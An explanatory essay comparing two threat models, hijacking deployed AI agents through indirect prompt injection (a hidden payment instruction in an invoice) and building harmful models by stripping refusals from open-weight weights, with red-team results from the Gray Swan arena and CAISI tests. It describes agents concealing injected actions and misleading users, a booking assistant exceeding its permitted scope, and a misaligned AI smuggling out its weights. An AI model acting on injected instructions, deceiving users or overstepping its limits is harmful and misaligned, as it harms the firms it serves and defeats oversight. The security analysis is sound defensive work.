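# Hijacking deployed AI systems and building harmful ones: two threat models compared

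## Two ways an attacker can get a harmful AI

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now write software, answer customers and, when a firm connects them to its accounts, pay bills. Most companies that develop them try to produce an aligned model, meaning one trained to serve the legitimate aims of its developer and users and to refuse to do serious harm. An attacker who wants a harmful AI system has to get around these efforts, and there are two broad ways to do so: hijacking a deployed system or building a harmful one.

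An attacker can hijack a deployed system that somebody else built to be safe, making it serve the attacker instead of the people it works for. Or the attacker can build a harmful model, either by training one from scratch or, far more cheaply, by modifying one that its developer has published. Each is a threat model, a term that *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) uses for a description of who might try to subvert a system, what they can do and what they want. The same criminal could target the same victim either way, but hijacking and building require different capabilities, so different people are in a position to prevent them.

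### Weights, and who holds them

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that are learned in training. To answer a question, a computer passes the text through many layers of these weights to produce a reply. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and change it.

In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, and it picks up much of what the text contains. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of data, to turn it into a usable assistant and teach it to refuse some requests. The refusals are stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, so more fine-tuning can weaken or erase them. Rescorla puts the cost of initial training at tens to hundreds of millions of dollars and calls later fine-tuning relatively inexpensive, so a thief targeting a single firm will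 fine-tune an existing model rather than train one from scratch.

Hosted models, such as Anthropic's Claude models, run on their provider's computers, and customers can reach them only through the provider's service. An open-weight model, such as DeepSeek's R1, is one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download, run and modify. (Such models are usually not fully open source, because the training code and data stay private.) *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with guidance from over 100 experts, describes a scale of access with steps in between, where some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model without giving them the weights. A customer could attempt malicious fine-tuning there too, to remove refusals or add harmful skills, but only on the provider's machines.

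Safeguards are the measures meant to stop harmful use, including trained refusals, filters on the model's inputs and outputs, and account checks. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, a post by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that the deployer of a hosted model keeps content filters around the model and full control over the points of access. Someone who has downloaded the weights can leave out the filters and has no account to check. Only the safeguards inside the weights remain, and AISI warns that people can strip safeguards from open-weight models quickly and cheaply. A model's tamper resistance is how much effort it takes to undo its safeguards once someone has the weights.

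### A theft by hidden instructions

Suppose a criminal wants to steal from a firm that has put an AI agent in charge of paying its suppliers. An agent is a model connected to tools, accounts or files so that it can act as well as answer. Rescorla explains that ordinary software around the model, called the agent wrapper, sends the model a request and a list of available tools. If the model needs a tool, it produces structured text that names the tool. The wrapper recognises this text, runs the tool and passes the result back, without notifying the user. The cycle repeats until the model produces a normal reply. So the model only produces text, and the wrapper turns some of that text into payments.

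The criminal sends the firm an invoice that looks ordinary to a clerk but contains text no person would notice, with directions to pay a different account. The agent reads the whole document, including that text. If the attack works, the model's next output is a call to the payment tool with the criminal's account number in it. The money then leaves through the firm's normal channel, without the criminal having broken into anything.

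Prompt injection means hijacking an AI agent with instructions. It is "indirect" when the attacker puts the instructions in material the agent reads, and so needs no direct access to the agent. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), defines agent hijacking this way and lists emails, files and websites as material that can carry the instructions.

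A model trained to serve a firm may follow instructions in a stranger's invoice because it receives the firm's instructions and the invoice together, as a single stream of text. Developers put markers between the parts, but the markers do not reliably keep them apart. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with an older attack in which text typed into a web form ran as a database command. Engineers fixed that by making the database always treat such input as data. David C argues that the same fix cannot be applied inside a language model, since it only ever predicts the next piece of text from the text so far. He proposes calling the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after the computer security term "confused deputy", which means a trusted program that an outsider tricks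 into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf.

David C concludes that developers may never eliminate prompt injection, and that they should limit what a confused agent can do. His argument is based on how current models work and doesn't include a figure for how often an attack on a particular agent will succeed. Researchers measure this frequency by experiment and report it as the attack success rate, the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts in a given test.

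The invoice is imaginary but plausible. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance written with cyber agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, describes a similar case. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only once, at the start. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's privileges, changes contracts and approves payments. This triggers no alerts, and the audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent took every action. The attacker enters through a tool rather than a document, but this is still hijacking because the deployed agent ends up working for somebody else. That scenario is also hypothetical, but Security Affairs' *Hidden Web Prompts Trick AI Agents Into Sending Money*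 describes a live website where ThreatLabz researchers found hidden instructions for AI coding assistants. The instructions presented a payment as a routine step towards getting an access key. Such a page is good evidence that somebody is attempting these attacks, but not that agents make the payments.

### The same theft with a downloaded model

If the firm has no payment agent, or tightly restricts the one it has, the criminal can download an open-weight model instead. As published, the model would refuse much of what the criminal wants, so the criminal has to remove its refusals. Doing this by fine-tuning takes some skill, but the criminal can rely on other people's expertise.

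*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) surveys the supply on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Keyword searches and crawls of known producers found 17,727 candidate repositories, which are project pages with their files. A language model classified 12,360 of them as connected with the removal of safeguards. Of these, 3,471 held original uncensored models and 8,164 held compressed copies, which generally need less powerful hardware. A search of the code-sharing site GitHub also found 1,643 applications that build in, recommend or default to an uncensored model. The same weights can appear in many repositories, and plenty of people dislike refusals for innocent reasons, so these counts don't measure the number of distinct models or of criminals. They do show that a criminal can download an uncensored model instead of fine-tuning one.

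The criminal runs the model on a private or rented machine and uses it to attack the firm. It drafts emails in the style of a known supplier, looks for flaws in the firm's website and helps write code to exploit them. It does not refuse, and no model provider keeps a record of the requests. But the model has no authority inside the firm, so it cannot pay an invoice itself. Each step towards the money depends on an ordinary weakness, such as a clerk who believes the email or a server that has not been updated.

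How much such a model helps depends on who is using it. In mid-2026 the security publication Lawfare judged that open-weight models could not run fully automated campaigns on request, but were speeding up experts' work. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) found that criminal use of self-hosted models was growing but still limited in practice. Both judgements will soon be out of date. Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones, so a downloaded model may soon be able to do what only a hosted one can do now.

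Marginal risk is the harm that a release or an attack adds beyond what was already possible by other means. Thousands of uncensored model repositories are already online, so one more model of middling ability adds almost nothing to the criminal's options, while a much more capable one might add a lot. Bengio and colleagues caution that marginal risk is hard to estimate, and that a series of releases, each with an acceptable marginal risk, can add up to a large increase in total risk.

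### Five questions about the two thefts

The loss to the firm may be identical. Its chances of preventing the theft, and everyone else's, are not.

| Question | Hijacking: instructions hidden in an invoice | Building: a downloaded model without refusals |
|---|---|---|
| What does the attacker need? | A way to put text in front of an agent that holds useful permissions. No weights and no training. | The weights, a computer that can run them, and either the skill to remove refusals or a copy without them. After that, a way into the firm. |
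| Whose permissions does the attack use? | The firm's, through its agent. | The attacker's own, until a stolen password or a deceived employee supplies more. |
| Who could notice? | The firm, its bank and the supplier who never gets paid. If the model is hosted, perhaps the provider. | The firm and its bank, once the attack reaches them. No model provider sees the preparation. |
| Who could stop it? | The firm, by limiting the agent's permissions or requiring a person's approval. The provider, in part, by training and filtering. | The developer, before release. Hosting sites, in part, by taking copies down. Then the firm's ordinary security, and the police. |
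| Can anyone recall or patch the system? | Yes. The firm can switch the agent off, and the provider of a hosted model can update it for every customer at once. | No. The developer can publish a safer version, but the attacker keeps the old one. |

Some of these answers need qualifying. If the firm's agent runs on an open-weight model, no provider is monitoring it and it gets no updates unless the firm installs them. The distinction between hosted and open-weight models therefore doesn't match the one between hijacking and building, although the two are easy to confuse. The "yes" in the last row is only partly true, because an update can make a model harder to fool with tricks its provider knows about, but if David C is right, the underlying confusability remains. The "no" for a published model also needs qualifying, since AISI notes that halting downloads can still slow the model's spread,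 even though nobody can retrieve the copies already made.

The criminal can also combine the two methods. A downloaded model can help write the hidden text for the invoice. Bengio and colleagues point out that attackers may also be able to find weaknesses in closed models by studying a similar open-weight model, where the closed models' provider can't monitor them.

### Cases between the two, and cases outside both

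Weight theft and distillation both start with someone else's hosted model and give the attacker a model they control. In weight theft, the attacker breaks into the provider's systems and takes the weights, which they can then modify as freely as if the weights had been public. In distillation, the attacker queries the hosted model and trains their own model on its outputs to copy its abilities. Poisoning works in the opposite direction, because the attacker interferes with training to affect a model that other people will deploy. The attacker slips material into the training data to change how the finished model behaves, which may include a backdoor (hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present). The victims are the people who later deploy the model in good faith.

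Jailbreaking is harder to classify. The attacker is a user who words requests to get past a model's safeguards. As in hijacking, the system belongs to someone else, and its provider can monitor and patch it. But a criminal who jailbreaks a chatbot gains only its answers and whatever tools that account already had, which gives them no more access to the firm's bank account than a downloaded model would.

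All of these cases involve an attacker, human or machine, unlike cases in which a model misbehaves on its own. ASD (2026) commented on an example of such misbehaviour that ABC News had reported that August. An AI assistant whose job was to reserve gym classes booked beyond the permitted period and took another customer off a waiting list. Nobody had hijacked the assistant or built it to do harm. It had found a way to complete its task that its user had not approved, which ASD classes as a risk of misalignment and unintended behaviour.

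The firm may not care much about the distinction when it decides what its payment agent is allowed to do. Rescorla recommends treating the model inside any agent as if it were maximally malicious, whatever the cause, and limiting the damage it can do. The cause matters more when someone has to trace the money or fix the fault, and there can be more than one. For example, if an agent that is misbehaving on its own plants instructions and the firm's payment agent follows them, the payment agent has been hijacked by another AI agent.

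## Arguments for and against separating the two threats

Sorting dangerous AI systems by their origins predates today's chatbots. *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) classifies them by when they become dangerous, before or after deployment, and by what makes them so: deliberate human action, human error, the system's environment, or changes the system makes to itself. The two times and four causes form a matrix of eight cells.

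| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | Weapons, software designed for crime, sabotage by an insider, deliberately unsafe training data | Hacking, false information, orders to do harm |
| By mistake | Design errors, badly chosen goals | Undetected faults, misunderstood commands |
| Environment | A complete AI from an unknown source, such as a signal from space | A cosmic ray or faulty chip that flips a critical bit |
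| Independently | A self-improving system that develops its own goals | A more advanced one that strips out the friendliness its makers added |

Building a harmful system falls mostly under "on purpose, before deployment", and hijacking a deployed one under "on purpose, after deployment". *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) makes the same division in a single line, saying that people can abuse AI by hacking an existing system or by deliberately creating an unethical one.

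The two threats fit the matrix only loosely, though. The cell that contains hijacking also contains the user who simply orders a system to do harm, and the cell that contains building also covers the poisoning of a model that other people will deploy in good faith. The matrix also doesn't settle where to place a criminal who downloads an open-weight model and removes its refusals. That change comes after deployment if deployment means the developer's release of the model, but before it if deployment means the criminal's first use of the model on someone. What matters in practice is that the criminal holds the weights, which a timeline doesn't record.

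Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, ran into a related difficulty when they adapted Yampolskiy's matrix to classify risks from 74 published frameworks. They placed 62% of the risks after deployment and 13% before it, and the other 25% either spanned both periods or came with no stated time. They acknowledge that these categories simplify matters, since developers now release, monitor, retrain and update a model in continuing cycles. (The percentages reflect how often authors listed a risk, and have no bearing on how often it occurs or how bad it is.)

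### Whether purpose-built AI is the hardest to defend against

Yampolskiy wanted to use the matrix to rank the dangers. Most safety research at the time was about bad design, but he thought researchers should worry more about AI that somebody makes malevolent on purpose. He called this the most dangerous type and the most difficult to defend against, mainly because a deliberate designer can include every other kind of fault as well. He added that people who doubt AI risk tend to dismiss the feared behaviours as side effects of particular designs, which may never appear in real systems, and that this objection doesn't apply to behaviour a designer includes deliberately.

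The reply to the doubters is sound. The claim about combining faults establishes less than it seems to, because it concerns the worst system anyone could build with unlimited skill and money, and real attackers have limited budgets. Being free to include every unsafe module is of little use to an attacker who can't make the modules. An ordinary criminal can't afford to train a leading model, and so is limited to the abilities of the best downloadable one. A hijacker may get a stronger hosted model, along with a payment tool and trusted access to the firm's other systems.

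Yampolskiy himself also weakens the ranking by concluding that little could be done against either of the deliberate categories once AI is widespread, which puts hijacking and building roughly level. He mentions the idea that a benevolent superintelligence might prevent malevolent ones if it came first, but he thinks this is very likely to fail. He also says that very little can prevent people from deliberately creating malevolent AI until doing so is a crime.

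Purpose-built AI is harder to defend against in the sense that fewer people can interfere with it. Nobody can recall or patch a criminal's private copy of a model, as they can a hijacked agent, so defenders have to rely on protecting the targets. But how much damage purpose-built AI does depends on its abilities and on what it can reach. A mediocre agent with access to a firm's bank account may do more harm than a much more capable model without that access.

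### Ngo's case against dividing misuse from misalignment

In a talk called *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, which drew on research done at OpenAI, Richard Ngo suggested dropping a different distinction, the one between misuse and misalignment. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is hypothetical AI that could do almost any intellectual work at least as well as people.) Misuse means people using AI to do bad things, and misalignment means an AI deciding to do them by itself. Ngo argued that a person has to direct each harmful step while AI is a tool, but can misuse an AI agent by giving it a harmful goal to pursue on its own. The agent then acts much as it would if it had arrived at the goal alone, so the two cases differ only at the start.

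Ngo argues that the technical work overlaps too. Developers can use many of the same tools to monitor a model for misalignment and its users for misuse. Looking for a model that behaves well until it has a chance to switch to another policy is similar to looking for a backdoor, because in both cases a rare input completely changes the model's behaviour. A hidden message from one AI that makes another misbehave would be similar to a jailbreak, though humans usually write jailbreaks.

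In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) separate misuse from misalignment because defences against a bad human differ from defences against a bad AI. However, their plans for both include monitoring and access restrictions. They also accept that the categories can mix, as when a misaligned AI recruits a malicious person to help it smuggle out its own weights. Ngo and the people who keep the distinction therefore largely agree about the technical overlap.

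Ngo thinks that who is involved matters more for governance. States have probably built most of the worst biological weapons, and a state will have capable AI whatever anyone publishes. Somebody mainly worried about states might therefore want more open models, to help with defence. Many people instead fear that terrorists will use open-weight models to make biological weapons, and conclude that developers should publish less. Ngo proposes analysing "misaligned coalitions", which are groups of humans and AIs that are trying to grab power illegitimately, such as terrorist groups and law-breaking companies. Outsiders usually don't need to know whether the humans or the AIs are in charge.

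Ngo's argument doesn't apply directly to hijacking and building, because a malicious person can do either, but some of it is still relevant. A firm's bank can hold a suspicious payment without knowing whether a hijacked AI or one built to cause harm was behind it. If a gang runs an uncensored model and has also hijacked a firm's agent, the police gain nothing by treating the gang as two coalitions.

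The technical half carries over poorly to a criminal's own copy of a model. Defenders need access to a model to monitor it or test it for a backdoor. Ngo reasonably assumes this access, because an AI company can examine its own model whether it distrusts the users or the model. A firm can also test an open-weight model that it has downloaded for its own use. But only the criminal can examine the criminal's copy. Here the initial difference between the threats, which Ngo would play down, is whether the attacker takes over somebody else's system or owns one, and the owner decides who can patch it, monitor it or turn it off.

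Dividing the threats by ownership also avoids some of the difficulty of classifying motives. *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post about risks to humanity's survival, objects that almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but plenty of people will accept some risk of it in return for a large personal benefit. Neither "accident" nor "misuse" describes them well. An investigator who wants to know whether an agent was hijacked has to find out whose agent it was and whom it ended up serving, but doesn't first have to decide whether the firm was unlucky or reckless to give it such wide permissions.

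### Weak actors, powerful actors and authorised ones

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, divides AI misuse into two kinds, according to how powerful the person misusing it already is. In the first, people who are currently weak gain the ability to do far more harm. This is mainly a problem where AI helps attackers more than defenders. The usual example is terrorists who use AI to design a biological weapon beyond their own skills; the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo seriously tried to make such weapons without AI and failed. In the second, people who are already powerful gain much more power. A head of government might use AI to seize permanent control of the state, or the chief executive of an AI company might use its models to take over.

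Both weak and powerful actors can hijack AI systems or build harmful ones. The thief who hijacks with an invoice and the thief who builds from a downloaded model are both weak actors. A powerful actor could hijack, as when an intelligence service turns a rival government's AI agents against it, or build, as when a company's leaders train a model with a secret loyalty to themselves. It is therefore hard to judge the stakes from how an attacker got a harmful AI, or to tell who can patch the system from how powerful the attacker is.

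The distinction between weak and powerful actors matters when choosing remedies. Robust refusals and leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data both help against weak actors. They are much less useful against the head of the AI company, who may be able to order a version without refusals. Shlegeris complains that people defend work on the terrorist problem as if it also addressed the concentration of power.

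Security measures leave the same gap. They can stop a thief from taking the weights or a hijacker from taking over an agent, but the people best placed to abuse a very capable system may be its authorized users. An official can turn a government's own AI on its citizens without hijacking or building anything. One reply is that the model's refusals are still an obstacle. If the standard model won't assist a coup, the chief executive has to ask for a special version, and the company can require other people to approve the request. This reply is reasonable for flagrant requests, but much weaker for something like closer surveillance of dissidents, which a government can pass off as ordinary police work.

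Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, reach a similar conclusion by asking what access people have. Users can try to talk a model into misbehaving, whereas its designers can retrain it. Anyone who steals the weights, or downloads published ones, is in effect a designer. An attacker who builds a harmful system by modifying a model therefore has the same technical powers as the developer's chief executive, but no colleagues who might object.

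### Aligned with whom?

Whether the criminal's modified model is misaligned depends on whose goals are the standard. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung treat alignment as a match between an AI's goals and those of some group, the "alignment target", which could be its designers, its users or all of humanity. A model that no longer refuses harmful requests and faithfully does what a thief asks is aligned with the thief but misaligned with its original developer, the firm it helps to rob and almost everyone else.

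Someone who steals an AI system also needs it to be aligned with them. As Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out, people can't carry out a long plan with an AI that doesn't reliably do what they want. Static alignment, in which the AI's goals happen to match the person's at the moment, may not last long enough. Dynamic alignment, in which the AI adapts as the person's wishes change, is much more useful to someone who has to improvise. The techniques that make models helpful and responsive are therefore valuable to criminals who can apply them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they are writing about future AGI and allow that alignment with a broad enough group could in principle avoid the problem.

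Shah and colleagues define misuse and misalignment in terms of the developer's intent. In misuse, a user deliberately causes harm that the developer did not intend; in misalignment, the AI knowingly does so. A published model that a criminal has modified counts as misuse under these definitions, because the original developer never wanted it used that way. The definitions work less well if the criminal trained the model from scratch, since the criminal is then the developer and intended the harm. They also fit a hijacked payment agent poorly, because the definition of misuse assumes the user is the adversary, and here the user is the victim.

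Even specialists use "alignment" to refer to different worries. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) contrasts the dangers of an AI's competence with those of its incompetence. People who mainly want to prevent an AI takeover may object to a proposal because it would make models more competent, even if it would also make them less likely to blunder. A stolen model that obeys the thief is dangerous because it is competent, even though it has no ambitions of its own.

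### The alignment paradox

West and Aydin (2024), in *The AI Alignment Paradox*, use "misalign" to mean "realign to opposing values", which is what a hijacker wants to do. They argue that the better developers align a model with their own values, the easier they may make it for someone else to realign it. To behave well, a model has to distinguish good behaviour from bad. Alignment training sharpens this distinction and separates it from the other things the model has learned. An attacker may then be able to reverse the distinction while leaving the model's skills intact.

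*The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) describes experiments with two small humanoid robots. One stood in for a human who had to choose between two buttons, and the other was an assistant that knew which button brought a reward. About once a second, the assistant's program considered five actions, such as pointing to a button or walking over to it, predicted the outcome of each and gave it a score, *q*. The score was based on either *q*ₕ, the value of the outcome to the human, or *q*ₑ, its value to the assistant. With *q* = *q*ₕ, the assistant waved its arms whenever the human headed for the wrong button. With *q* = *q*ₑ, it ignored the human and went for the reward itself. With *q* = −*q*ₕ, it directed the human away from the right button. The three versions differed by one line and shared the code for predicting outcomes, which was the difficult part.

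In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), Winfield described a robot's few lines of ethical rules as "a single point of vulnerability". Vanderelst and Winfield had considered making robots check their rules with a secure server and shut down if the check failed, but doubted that this would deter a determined designer or hacker. They concluded that preventing misuse is beyond the scope of engineering and requires governance backed by legislation.

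A language model has no such line of code, but West and Aydin claim that something comparable exists in its internal state, the long list of numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Their example is answers that favour a particular politician. If *v*(*x*) is the state just before a neutral answer to a prompt *x*, and *v*⁺(*x*) the state just before a favourable one, then *v*⁺(*x*) ≈ *v*(*x*) + *c*, where *c* is roughly the same for every prompt. Adding *c* tilts the answer towards the politician, and subtracting it tilts the answer away. They reason that in a better-aligned model, the corresponding *c* for good and bad behaviour captures the difference more accurately, and so is more useful to an attacker.

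An attacker needs access to the model's internals to do this, so it counts as building a harmful system. West and Aydin also see the paradox in jailbreaking, which requires only a user account, and in using a second model to rewrite the answers of an unmodified aligned model. In their example, an autocratic state that can't afford to train its own chatbot rewrites a foreign chatbot's answers before its citizens see them. The theft by invoice doesn't quite fit this pattern, because the payment agent may distinguish good from bad perfectly well and still be mistaken about whose instructions it is reading. If the paradox holds, it matters much more for building and jailbreaking than for indirect prompt injection.

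West and Aydin's examples make it plausible that people can turn aligned models, but the paradox is the further claim that *better* alignment makes this easier. A good test would compare equally capable models that differ only in how thoroughly their developers aligned them, measuring the effort needed to turn each one without damaging its skills. The results would support the paradox if the better-aligned models took less effort, and count against it otherwise. Experiments on removing refusals are relevant only if they make this comparison.

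*Safety Paradox* (Hoang, Le and colleagues, 2026) offers the best evidence for separating the two threats. Across 30 open-weight models, those better at recognising unsafe content were also more vulnerable to one particular jailbreak, with a correlation of 0.80. Size and age could partly explain this, since the resistant models tended to be small or old. However, the team also trained four models to judge safety better or worse, without much effect on their general abilities. Better judgement raised the attack's success rate in all four, by between 2 and 12 percentage points, and worse judgement lowered it in all four. The fall was 57 points in one model and less than 4 in each of the others, so the direction of the effect is better supported than its size. The attack exploits a model's ability to recognise harm, which is only one part of alignment, so the result doesn't necessarily extend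 to a model's willingness to refuse.

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) reports a result closer to the opposite. The researchers used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, and devoted 5% of the training data to conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and caution. A comparison model got the same amount of ordinary training. When both were prompted to act as bad medical advisers, the comparison model's average score on five health evaluations fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trait-trained model's fell only from 0.455 to 0.336. Prompts to act as a good adviser helped both models about equally, so the trait training had not just made the model harder to steer in general.

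Their results for malicious fine-tuning are less reassuring. After training on bad medical advice, the model with the beneficial traits lost 0.26 points less than a comparison model on broader tests of alignment, but only 0.07 less on the medical tests themselves. An attacker who fine-tunes a model for one harmful purpose mostly cares about that purpose, and the protection there was slight. Jagadeesh and colleagues also acknowledge that the benefit may come from reinforcement learning in general, because the comparison model had received none.

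A clear distinction between good and bad is useful to developers as well. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) reports experiments that varied the amount of toxic text in the pre-training data. Models trained on more of it had a cleaner internal representation of toxicity. They produced more toxic output at first but were easier to detoxify afterwards, at least until the share of toxic text became too large. If that is right, anyone who can alter a model can use the feature that worries West and Aydin, and the outcome depends on who alters the model last. That is normally the provider for a hosted model and whoever has the copy for a downloaded one.

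## Experiments on hijacking AI agents and preventing it

A hijacker changes only what a model reads, not its weights. In most hijacking experiments, researchers therefore give an agent an ordinary task, place hostile instructions in material it will come across, and count how often it follows them.

### How an injected instruction becomes an action

In the invoice theft, the model receives the firm's instructions and the criminal's in one stream of text. It has been fine-tuned to act on requests, and a request inside an invoice looks much like any other. The developer marks where the invoice begins and ends, but an attacker can write passages that resemble those markers, a user's message, or the model's own reasoning. If the model treats such a passage as genuine, it may then output a payment call. The wrapper checks that the call is properly formed and that the agent is allowed to use the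 payment tool. The call passes both checks, so the payment goes out with the firm's authority.

Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) reviewed 98 sources on attacks against agents in *Agents of Chaos*. They point out that hostile text can sit in an agent's memory or in a collection of documents until the agent retrieves it, perhaps in a later session. A firm that searched only that day's emails for the cause of such a delayed attack would not find it.

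### Old attacks and new ones

In January 2025 the US government's CAISI published an experiment that changed how people test agents. It used AgentDojo, a testing framework from ETH Zurich that simulates an office, a travel service, a bank and the messaging program Slack. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then one of the models most resistant to hijacking. AgentDojo's strongest built-in attack succeeded 11% of the time.

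CAISI and Britain's AISI then developed new attacks against this particular model, using a random sample of the office tasks. Their best attack succeeded 81% of the time on office tasks they had held back. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, which they weren't designed for. The model is now obsolete, but because both measurements used the same model, the comparison still shows that a low success rate can simply mean the attacks are old.

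### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

One remedy is to let people keep inventing attacks throughout the test. Gray Swan AI, a security company, did this in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a three-week public competition with $40,000 in prizes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues reported the results in March 2026 in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 attempts succeeded, including some against every model.

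Each scenario specified a harmless task, a place where the attacker could put text, and a harmful action related to the task. In one, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker had to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from the summary. Eighteen scenarios involved agents using tools such as email or shopping services, 15 involved coding agents, and eight involved agents operating a computer through its screen. The organisers gave the models random false names so that participants couldn't pick targets by reputation.

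The attack also had to stay hidden from the user. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model scored the agent's final reply on whether it concealed the injection and the action. Some scenarios also required the agent to give the user a false explanation. Thirty-two scenarios used both checks, seven used only the program and two used only the language model.

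The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates count only attacks in which the agent took the harmful action and its reply passed a check for concealment. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply passed the check in roughly half of those cases, compared with only about a quarter for Claude Opus 4.5. A firm that loses money to such an attack may not care whether the agent admitted sending it, in which case the firm's risk is about two to four times the published rate.

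The published success rates divide the successes by all attempts, including those that participants never submitted for judging. Participants could try an attack, read the agent's response and revise the attack before submitting it. They submitted 67,634 attempts, of which about 13% succeeded. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. The rates therefore reflect attempts by both experts and beginners, including many rough drafts.

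Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks, in which the attacker plants one text and cannot adapt it as the agent responds. Participants could read the whole conversation up to the point of injection and knew exactly which action to aim for. A real attacker would usually have to guess both. The organisers also asked vendors to turn off the extra filters that some normally run.

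The term "upper bound" fairly describes what the participants knew, but not how skilled they were. An expert who concentrates on one weak scenario could do far better than the crowd's average, and automated attackers have since done so.

### Attacks that work on several models

After the competition, the researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks against all 13 models and two others. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes the same one-way pattern.

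The sample of 44 attacks is small, and participants often adapted a successful attack for use on another model, which may exaggerate how well attacks transfer. Successful attacks also didn't always work when repeated on the same model. Still, the direction of transfer is clear enough to affect a firm's choice of model. A criminal who doesn't know which model a firm uses can develop an attack against the most resistant one available and have a good chance of it working on the rest.

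Some attacks needed almost no changes to work across scenarios and models. One participant submitted 63 nearly identical texts that presented the agent's situation as a simulation, and together they worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues infer that the weakness comes from something the models share, such as how developers train them to follow instructions. That seems likely, although participants may also have tried the same few tricks everywhere because they had all read about them.

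### From one attempt to many

An attacker who can send one invoice can usually send another. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the probability of at least one success is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

An attacker needs 139 tries for an even chance of succeeding at least once at the Arena's lowest success rate (*p* = 0.5%), and eight tries at its highest (8.5%).

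This is only an illustration, because the Arena's rates are averages over very different situations. Participants found a successful attack on Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results. In the others, the true success rate of attacks may be close to zero, and an attacker could keep failing for a very long time. Attempts also aren't independent. If a model detects a trick, it will probably detect a close copy, while an attacker who learns from each failure may improve.

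Measured success rates over repeated tries can differ greatly from what the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a separate Gray Swan test in which strong attacks succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time on one try, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. The last column below shows a hypothetical case in which each try succeeds 7% of the time against two thirds of the targets and never against the rest.

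| Tries | Formula with *p* = 4.7% | Measured | Two thirds at 7%, the rest at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% | 34% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% | 67% |

The imaginary mixture fits much better. Other mixtures would fit too, so this doesn't prove that a third of the targets were invulnerable. Whenever targets differ in difficulty, a formula that uses their average rate overestimates the chance of success over repeated tries. It does so for CAISI's older experiment too, where the average success rate over five harmful tasks rose from 57% on one try to 80% over 25, while the formula predicts near certainty.

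In the Arena itself, successes accumulated at a roughly constant rate. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, stresses that there was no plateau and adds that even a 0.5% success rate is serious for agents that process thousands of external inputs a day. That rate is the share of attacks that succeed, so the risk also depends on how many of the inputs are attacks. An agent that reads thousands of documents a day will face very few attacks if only one document in a million is hostile, but the concern is justified if a criminal can send it as many documents as they like.

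### Newer models and stronger attackers

Gray Swan turned the competition's attacks into a benchmark, a standard test it can repeat on new models. In July, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) relayed the latest scores in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. An attacker succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

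By September Gray Swan had added new scenarios and attacks. On the updated benchmark, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 puts that model at 0.1% on one attempt and 1.0% within 15. Opus 5, which had scored 2.0% in July, now scored 4.8%. The newer attacks probably explain much of the difference, although Anthropic had also changed the safeguards that were running during the test. The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, stood at 9.2%, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. (Anthropic has since released a successor, described in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).)

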